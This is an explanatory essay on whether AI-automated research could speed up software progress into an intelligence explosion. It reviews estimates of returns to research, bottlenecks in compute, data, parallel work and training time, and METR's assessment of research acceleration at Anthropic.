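The most worrying source of error in these estimates is that compute grew rapidly throughout the period they cover. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to software may have been possible only because of this growth. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which Epoch AI describes, show how gains from software can depend on compute. The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. In training runs of 10^15 calculations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. In runs thirty times larger, it was 26 times as efficient. If that trend continued to 10^23 calculations, about the size of the largest runs they considered, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

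Most of that advantage came from switching to the transformer and from better balancing the size of a model against the amount of its training data. After these discoveries, efficiency could keep rising for years simply because companies trained larger models. An automated workforce with a fixed stock of chips would not get those gains. It is unclear how much this lowers r, because the calculation extends the trend to a scale 100,000 times that of the largest experiment. Ho also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data explains this.

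Errors in measuring research effort could make r too high or too low. A count of language-model papers omits work on residual connections, which transformers use but which owe much to computer vision research. Chan and colleagues, who describe the measure as a count of authors, explain that omitting some effort does not distort the estimate if it grew at the same rate as the effort included. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute probably grew more slowly in universities than in companies. If so, adding university research to the OpenAI figures would reduce the growth of inputs and raise r. But AI companies now also spend billions of dollars on training data and practice environments. If that spending grew faster than the number of researchers, some of the progress attributed to researchers came from the spending, and r is too high.

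Most estimates measure training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how much computing power a finished model needs to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore estimates how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has fallen. The estimate comes from the prices of models that anyone can download and run, after removing the effect of better hardware. Efficiency grew about 3.2-fold a year, or by 1.17 in natural logarithms. Because the evidence covers few models over a short period, the paper pools this figure with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers the growth rate to 0.92 a year. Staff at the leading companies grew by 0.86 a year on the same logarithmic scale.

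Dividing the pooled figure by staff growth gives an r of 1.07, while the running-efficiency figure alone gives 1.36. Both are above 1, which supports acceleration, but 1.07 is only barely so. The calculation also counts only staff as research input, although experiment compute was growing quickly too. Crediting all the progress to staff overstates the returns to labour.

Some omissions from these estimates suggest that r is higher. Most estimates cover only the first and largest stage of training. They miss later improvements that have been an important source of recent progress, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers or giving it better tools. Counting researchers may also understate the value of better ones. A huge number of mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one exceptional researcher would have, and Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies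 of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact. But they also note, as others often do not, that if researchers measured output directly as intelligence, it might show much slower growth than efficiency does, which would lower r.

### An attempt to correct the errors

Davidson and Houlden tried to quantify many of these corrections. They extended an earlier paper by Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025), who argued that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to keep accelerating after full automation. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which they consider the best available evidence.

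| Correction | Reason | r after it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | History of training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More capable models | A better researcher is worth more than an extra copy | 2.8 |
| Gains after initial training | Better fine-tuning, prompting and tools | 4 |
| No growth in experiments | The stock of chips stays fixed | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware | Earlier researchers could look for easy gains at each larger scale | 1.7 |
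| Progress before full automation | Software will already be closer to its limits | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the first only because several large corrections nearly cancel. Some of the corrections have at least a little evidence behind them. To allow for lost hardware growth, for example, the pair compared two measures of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every nine months on one measure, but only every sixteen months on the other, which held performance fixed. Other corrections are closer to guesses, so the pair give r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of 1.2. They spread probability evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the probability above 1. Their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate follows directly from this choice of range.

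The correction for capability matters most. It doubles r, based on estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without it, r falls below 1 even before the last correction. Davidson and Houlden also considered the case where software only lets models run on less compute, and got an r of 1 to 2, but they left out the downward corrections. If the two corrections for fixed compute also apply in that case, the range falls to about 0.4 to 0.8. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on smarter AI researchers being worth far more than additional ones. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it for AI that does research by itself.

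Progress could still speed up dramatically with a low r, because full automation would suddenly increase labour before any feedback began. The pair imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with thirty equally capable systems, each thinking thirty times as fast. In their model, the extra numbers make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15 times. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28 times. The pair chose a median estimate of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32, to be cautious and partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements.

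Suppose progress becomes eight times faster overnight and then slows as in the earlier example, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1. Software doubles fifteen times before progress returns to its original pace. Those doublings take a little over two years, compared with more than five and a half at today's speed. Software ends up more than 30,000 times better without any self-sustaining acceleration.

### How far could software improve?

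If r starts above 1, the acceleration can last only while there is room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden made one of the few attempts to estimate that room, by comparing AI with human learning. By one estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. They guessed that training the first AI able to automate its own research would take about 10^28. The brain would then learn 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, more efficiently than the AI. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they put the gap at between two and six orders of magnitude.

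They then asked how much better than the brain a learning system could be. The gap could be large, partly because people don't live long enough to see much data. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections between its cells but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in thirty years, at one a second. Language models learn most efficiently with about twenty pieces of data for each adjustable number. If a similar rule held for brains, a smaller system with far more data could need 10 to 100,000 times less computation to match a brain. Most of what a person learns is also irrelevant to AI research, and better teaching material would help. Further gains might come from algorithms that don't have to work in living tissue, and from AI systems that exchange information more directly than people can in words.

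Multiplying all these factors gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. The pair reduced the upper figure to 10 because some gains might be counted twice. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the range to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They treat this as room for 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, since better software and more chips have together multiplied effective training compute by about ten a year.

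The first few orders of magnitude are the most credible part of this range, because the brain shows that such efficient learning is physically possible. It doesn't show that AI researchers could find an equally efficient method on the chips they have. The evidence for gains beyond the brain's efficiency is much weaker, because nobody knows whether a rule for language models applies to brains, and most of the other factors are guesses. The largest documented gain the pair could find was a hundredfold over three years, in the training of models equivalent to GPT-2, so even their lowest estimate of a millionfold far exceeds any gain they found.

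A distant limit wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration either. In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away. r drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, ending the acceleration when training has become about 70 times more efficient. If r started at 2.4, the acceleration would last for more than six orders of magnitude. The steady decline is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, or collapse much earlier because further progress needs enormous experiments.

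The feedback is also weak while it lasts. With the median values, the second doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first, so nearly all the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. In a typical run of the model, progress therefore jumps sharply at the start, speeds up modestly after that and then slows down.

The pair ran the model many times with values drawn from their ranges. In about 60% of runs, more than three years of overall AI progress took place within one year, with three years being roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. In about 20% of runs, more than ten years of progress took place within one year. That figure rose to about 30% when they let AI speed up research gradually before full automation, mainly because this version starts with a higher r and a more distant limit. They warn against putting much faith in the specific numbers, and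 the rise from 20% to 30% shows how much these depend on the way the model is set up.

In the main version of the model, the stock of chips stays fixed and people never pause the work to check it. Davidson and Houlden's two corrections for fixed compute reduce r from 4 to 1.7. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, if compute matters as much as its two-thirds share of research spending suggests, r should fall to a third of its original value, which puts all their estimates below 1. The same reduction would take Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 1.3, and to about 0.9 after their last correction. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well labour can replace compute at four leading AI companies, but two versions of its model give conflicting answers.

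## Could limits on compute, data or time stop the acceleration?

The two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model give different predictions for an AI company that suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips. The extra researchers could design experiments more carefully, abandon unpromising ones early and learn more from each result. If that worked well enough, labour would take the place of compute, and economists would call the two inputs substitutes. But if researchers still had to run large, compute-heavy tests before anyone could trust an idea, most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips. Labour and compute would then be complements, and adding more of one would help little without more of the other.

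### How much can extra labour do with the same chips?

Economists cover both cases with one formula, the constant-elasticity production function. Write *K* for experiment compute, *L* for research labour and *Y* for the pace of research, and set all three to 1 today:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α (alpha) is the initial importance of compute, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). σ is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

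If ρ is above 0 (σ above 1), the inputs are substitutes, and adding labour can speed up research without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term remains, and with *K* still at 1, the pace cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is (1/2)^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. With ρ = −1, it is only 2 times. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling, though each extra researcher adds less than the last.

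| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Those values would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace. A study of American manufacturing gives −0.4, and sceptics have used that figure to argue that a software-driven explosion would stop before software became ten times more efficient.

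The ceilings also depend on the weights, and equal weights are only a convenient choice. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight in their calculation for OpenAI. With that weight and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6.

Once research effort reaches its ceiling, progress slows, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the same effort brings smaller and smaller proportional gains. Whitfill and Wu show that if the inputs to research are complements and the stock of chips is fixed, explosive growth could continue only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion on their own. A negative ρ therefore makes the acceleration temporary, though it could still be very large. The ceiling rises in proportion to experiment compute, so companies could keep progress going by buying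 more chips, but only as fast as factories can supply them.

### What four AI companies chose to buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself, using the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Companies want as much research as possible for their money, so their response to prices is a clue to how well compute and researchers can replace each other. Over this period, the price of a calculation fell steeply compared with researchers' wages. Companies should have shifted their spending towards compute if the two are substitutes, but if they are complements, companies should have bought only a little more compute per researcher and spent a larger share on wages.

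The simpler version of the model treats compute as the input. Companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes the inputs strong substitutes. The other version counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so much that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for them anyway, as buyers do with complements, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

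The disagreement depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models, and 27 observations, one per company per year, are too few to settle it. The figures for the companies' research compute were also largely guesses. Whitfill and Wu started from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they concede that their estimate for the near-frontier version could therefore be badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

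Even the simpler version's result depends on how compute is priced. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. With equal weights, that value would cap the pace at roughly 300 times today's. Their data are too weak to justify much confidence in either estimate.

### Is AI research less constrained than a factory?

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a milder compute bottleneck in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour many thousands of times. Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input, which fast-thinking AI researchers might do in days.

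Estimates from factories also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Davidson mentions a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. This suggests that researchers' ability matters a great deal, but the survey was small, and the answers were guesses about a range of ability that already exists.

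He also argues that the experiments research depends on need less compute as software improves. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs in the formula then double, so the pace of research doubles whatever the value of ρ. The condition for acceleration is again r > 1, as it would be without a compute bottleneck.

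A sceptic can answer that companies would use the same efficiency gains to train better models, and experiments would have to keep up with those models, so the number of near-frontier experiments would stay the same. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small models already works. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed improvement like this only raises the limit. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to remove it.

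Davidson also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over a decade, without an obvious slowdown in software progress. This is good evidence against a very tight compute bottleneck. However, the larger training runs may have produced some of that progress and so hidden the effect of fewer experiments.

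Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds the low ceilings implausible. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers would probably make progress at least ten times as fast as today. He formed this judgement partly in conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has measured it. He also says that the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown more than a thousandfold. But the difference already looks large at a thousandfold in the table, where the pace is 10 for −0.2 and 32 for 0.

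Overall, he gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year. Ho, in Epoch AI's essay on software progress, expects stronger compute bottlenecks but still gives a similar outcome about a 15% chance, so their forecasts differ less than their arguments suggest.

A randomised trial would be much better evidence. Whitfill and Wu say they plan such trials but give no design. A company could give many teams the same starting software and goal, and randomly assign each team a different amount of labour and compute. The range of labour would have to be wide, because with ten times the labour, the paces in the table for ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2 are 3.2 and 2.8, which would be hard to distinguish in a noisy experiment. With a thousand times the labour, they are 32 and 10. A company couldn't hire enough people for that, but it could run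 enough AI agents. Judges would have to test each team's improvements in a large training run, since changes that work only in small models would make compute look less important than it is.

Simply watching a company is less informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for them at the same time, which makes the effects of labour and compute hard to separate. This is one reason to be cautious about a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises that finding as no observed bottlenecks at Anthropic.

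### Gains that appear only with more compute

Compute can limit software progress even if experiments need little of it, because some gains appear only in larger training runs. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

Epoch AI gives a reason to suspect that much of the measured progress came from bigger training runs as well as new ideas. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, it would have grown about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, but the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to account for that. Some ideas are also useless until models are big enough. For example, training GPT-2 to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time. Conversely, an OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-4.5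 has said that many changes look good in small models and then fail in large ones.

The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues is still thin, because they had to extend their trends far beyond the sizes they tested. At 10^23 calculations, their results imply efficiency gains of 2.23-fold a year, well below Ho's best guess of tenfold. They did not test improvements in data or in training after the initial stage. Ho considers both scale and better data important, but doubts that either fully explains the measured progress.

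Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that larger training runs have not been the main source of progress. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations. Outsiders had typically guessed higher. A forum user, backslashN (2026), relays a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a large later stage of training.

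Kaplan can see figures that outside researchers have to guess, so his statement is strong evidence that software can advance the frontier without enormous training runs. It doesn't show how much the same algorithms would have gained in smaller runs, or how much compute the company used on experiments to find them. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His evidence about training runs weakens the case for a bottleneck in training compute, but experiment compute remains a serious constraint.

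If the important gains do depend on scale, a fixed stock of chips would lower r and could end a software-driven acceleration early. If they depend on it only partly, progress would be slower but could still accelerate. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparisons in much larger runs. They would remove each major improvement of recent years, including improvements in data, from a modern training recipe and measure the loss of efficiency at several sizes. Gains that stay constant across sizes would still be available to AI researchers without new chips.

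### Running out of useful data

Language models learned mostly from text that people had already written. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. People also write demonstrations for models to copy, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills that nobody has.

Models can now produce some of their own training data. In mathematics and coding, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI agent can change a training recipe, run it and measure whether the result improved. But these experiments use compute, so a shortage of data can turn into a shortage of compute.

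Data from a stronger model can also be used to train a weaker one with much less compute, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger language model and needed only 3% of the compute. This would help a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. But distillation requires an existing better model, so it does not by itself extend what the best model can do.

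Outside mathematics and code, answers are harder to check. A biologist may have to wait weeks for a result, and the result may be ambiguous. Ord adds that existing data contain little of the knowledge that people don't put into words, and that progress may level off wherever there is no reliable way to score an answer. Data limits are therefore unlikely to stop an acceleration in work that computers can check quickly, but they could stop the same gains from reaching other fields.

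To test this, a company could train copies of one model with equal compute, some on human-prepared material and some on AI-generated material. Experts who did not know how each copy was trained would then judge the copies on unfamiliar work, including work with no automatic score. If the copies trained on AI-generated material kept improving over several rounds, including on the work with no automatic score, data would be much less of a concern.

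### Tasks that AI still cannot do

Research also slows down if AI can do most of the work but not all of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model output as depending on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. As machines get better at some tasks, the remaining ones take up more of the time and money. Growth then depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve.

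Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to research. The benefit of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose researchers have to do every task in turn and each takes the same time. An infinitely fast AI that does half of the tasks makes research only twice as fast. An AI that is ten times as fast as people but does 95% of the tasks makes research nearly seven times as fast. For AI research, the share of tasks automated may therefore matter more than how well AI does a few of them.

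In the same example, halving the share of tasks that still need people doubles the limit on speed. The bottleneck only delays the acceleration if that share halves every six months, but the limit becomes permanent if the share stops falling. Similarly, in a theoretical model by Chan and colleagues, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion even though some tasks resist automation for a while. Hardware also improves in that model, so the result is weaker support for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips.

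Nobody knows which research tasks AI will take longest to master. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days. A company could investigate by having AI agents carry out whole research projects, with human help allowed on only one kind of task at a time, such as choosing experiments or diagnosing failed training runs. The main bottleneck would be the kind of task where human help saved the most time. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the same tasks remain difficult or whether AI masters them one after another.

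### Too many researchers at once

Even if AI can do every task, a million AI researchers may not be much more useful than a thousand. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from the fact that a second copy of a machine is useful, while a second copy of an idea, such as a research paper, is nearly worthless. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results.

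The usual models allow for some duplication, but they also assume that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it with today's tools, because they have to design improvements, install them and test them in sequence. Similarly, many of the calculations in an AI training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they don't necessarily make each one finish sooner.

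Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once. The number of researchers or this technology, whichever is scarcer, limits useful research effort. If the technology improves as fast as the workforce grows, the usual forecasts do not change. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

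The Jones model gives a rough threshold for acceleration to continue. With r = 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' worked example, each doubling of the workforce would have to come with at least 0.72 doublings in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. With r = 1.07, the figure is 0.93, which leaves hardly any room for a bottleneck.

If Trammell is right that researchers themselves were usually the scarcer input, past data can't show how quickly this capacity would grow. AI researchers might start with a large advantage, because new copies can share code, records and everything they have learned without years of education. But that would be a one-time gain, and identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies may eventually be able to train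 AI researchers to think in more varied ways than people do, but he says that today's AI researchers are much less varied than people.

He proposes an experiment that companies could run now. They would give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, cheaper to train, and measure each team's progress over a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Better coordination tools should raise that size, and the experiment could measure by how much. It would also be useful to vary the compute. If more compute made the extra agents productive again, the problem would be a shortage of chips rather than poor coordination.

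### Waiting for training runs

A better model can't help with research until it has been trained, and the longest training runs take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time, rules out growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, but growth could still be extremely fast.

Davidson defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. If a new generation arrives every three months, each would have to be about 18 times as efficient as the one before to reach that rate, whereas with a new generation every month, a 2.6-fold gain each time would be enough. Long training runs therefore don't stop an acceleration, but a very fast one would require implausibly large gains per generation unless AI can also shorten the time between generations.

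Better software could shorten a training run by reducing the calculations needed for a given model. A tenfold gain in efficiency might cut a three-month run to nine days. But a company that uses the gain for speed can't also use it to train a more capable model, and calculations that must happen in sequence may not shrink by as much. A company could also avoid starting a new run by improving an existing model with further training or better tools. Ord expects the quickest loops of improvement to run out of gains soon if the rest of the system stays the same. For instance, an agent that only redesigns the software around itself is unlikely to keep improving for long.

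Ord suggests that policymakers consider requiring leading companies to report their generation times, both for initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows. Doubling times are not enough, because a loop that doubles capability in one month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two. Companies could also test how much they need new training runs. One team would repeatedly improve an existing model, while another would use the same compute to train new ones from scratch. If the first team kept up for many rounds, three-month training runs would cause little delay. If it fell behind after two or three rounds, the length of a full training run would largely determine the pace of improvement.

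## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

Most experiments that could measure these limits would have to take place inside an AI company, where outsiders rarely get access. The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

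### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

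The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could date these models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them. The internal access date matters because a model can help build its successor before anyone outside the company has seen it. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's test scores.

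Its main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. A model gets a high rating if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if only highly rated models do well on it, so a statistical procedure estimates both together. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the ratings over time before a break and another after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one.

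METR found that the ratings of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's rating, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR varied its analysis in other reasonable ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

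The range is so wide partly because AECI, like a chess rating, has no natural unit. Recent gains look larger if analysts assume that the hardest tasks lie further apart on the scale, and much of the acceleration disappears if they assume the tasks lie closer together.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier ratings may have been too low, so some of the apparent acceleration may only be a correction. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

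A single jump could also look like a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could be explained by one jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that much harder to believe, because progress stays fast after the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. The same user noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably different versions of them, so the chart contains less independent evidence than the number of points suggests.

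METR based its overall judgement on more than AECI. Most of the team thought the pace was roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The public numbers make some acceleration likely but do not show whether it was modest or large.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. It guesses that AI's share is about 80%, and calls this estimate substantially uncertain.

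Causes of faster progress multiply each other, so this calculation divides the doubling between them on a logarithmic scale. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling, it multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, rather than 1.8, and everything else multiplies it by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar figure, 1.7, from METR's estimates. The table applies the same calculation to other values.

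| Overall pace compared with before | Speed-up from AI if it explains half | Speed-up from AI if it explains 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but with AI the team could test many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

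The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In 2024, OpenAI's models caused the public version of the capabilities index to start rising about twice as fast, at about the time OpenAI introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents with the speedup, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, so the acceleration that METR found might be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later.

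This objection is serious because OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents. If agents were the main cause, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time, but nostalgebraist sees only one speed-up at each company. However, the public index leaves out OpenAI's unreleased models. The objection also explains the start of Anthropic's acceleration better than its continuation, and METR already accepts that other factors mattered a great deal at the start. The disagreement is therefore about what kept progress fast during 2026. Experiment compute may also have contributed, as Tadepalli argued, because ruling out training compute does not rule it out.

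AI was mainly helping people do research. METR reports that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers described early signs that it soon might.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could say when it had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. METR lists several things it saw but could not describe publicly, including estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

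The missing information is what outsiders would most need to test these claims. Direct estimates of algorithmic progress could show whether Anthropic's software was really improving faster or whether its models had only become better at benchmarks. Evidence on bottlenecks would help show whether the acceleration could continue. Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Outsiders can therefore examine part of the case that progress sped up, but hardly any of the reasoning that attributes this to AI.

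Readers have to trust METR instead. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it disclosed its conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

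Anthropic explained that the missing details could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. That is believable, but the same reason would justify hiding almost any good evidence of faster research.

The company was also about to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that the sale was due later that month and could be the biggest of its kind ever. Investors like to hear that a company's products are improving quickly, so Anthropic had a reason to welcome METR's headline. But its chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and evidence of a runaway pace could bring regulation. Because these motives conflict,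 there is no simple correction for bias. The sale does not make the figures wrong, but it makes evidence not selected by Anthropic much more valuable.

In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. This was true, but it left out that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, according to Brinsa. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A factor of two matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy uses a similar threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early-warning version of that threshold in July.

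### What code counts and staff estimates can show

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it reports, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited such figures, which came out days after Anthropic filed to go public. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) is also a company's account of its own work.

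The share of code that AI writes shows how much coding people have delegated, but not how much faster they get results. If Claude writes a page of code and an engineer spends the afternoon checking it, the AI-written share is still 100%. Anthropic itself says that an eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

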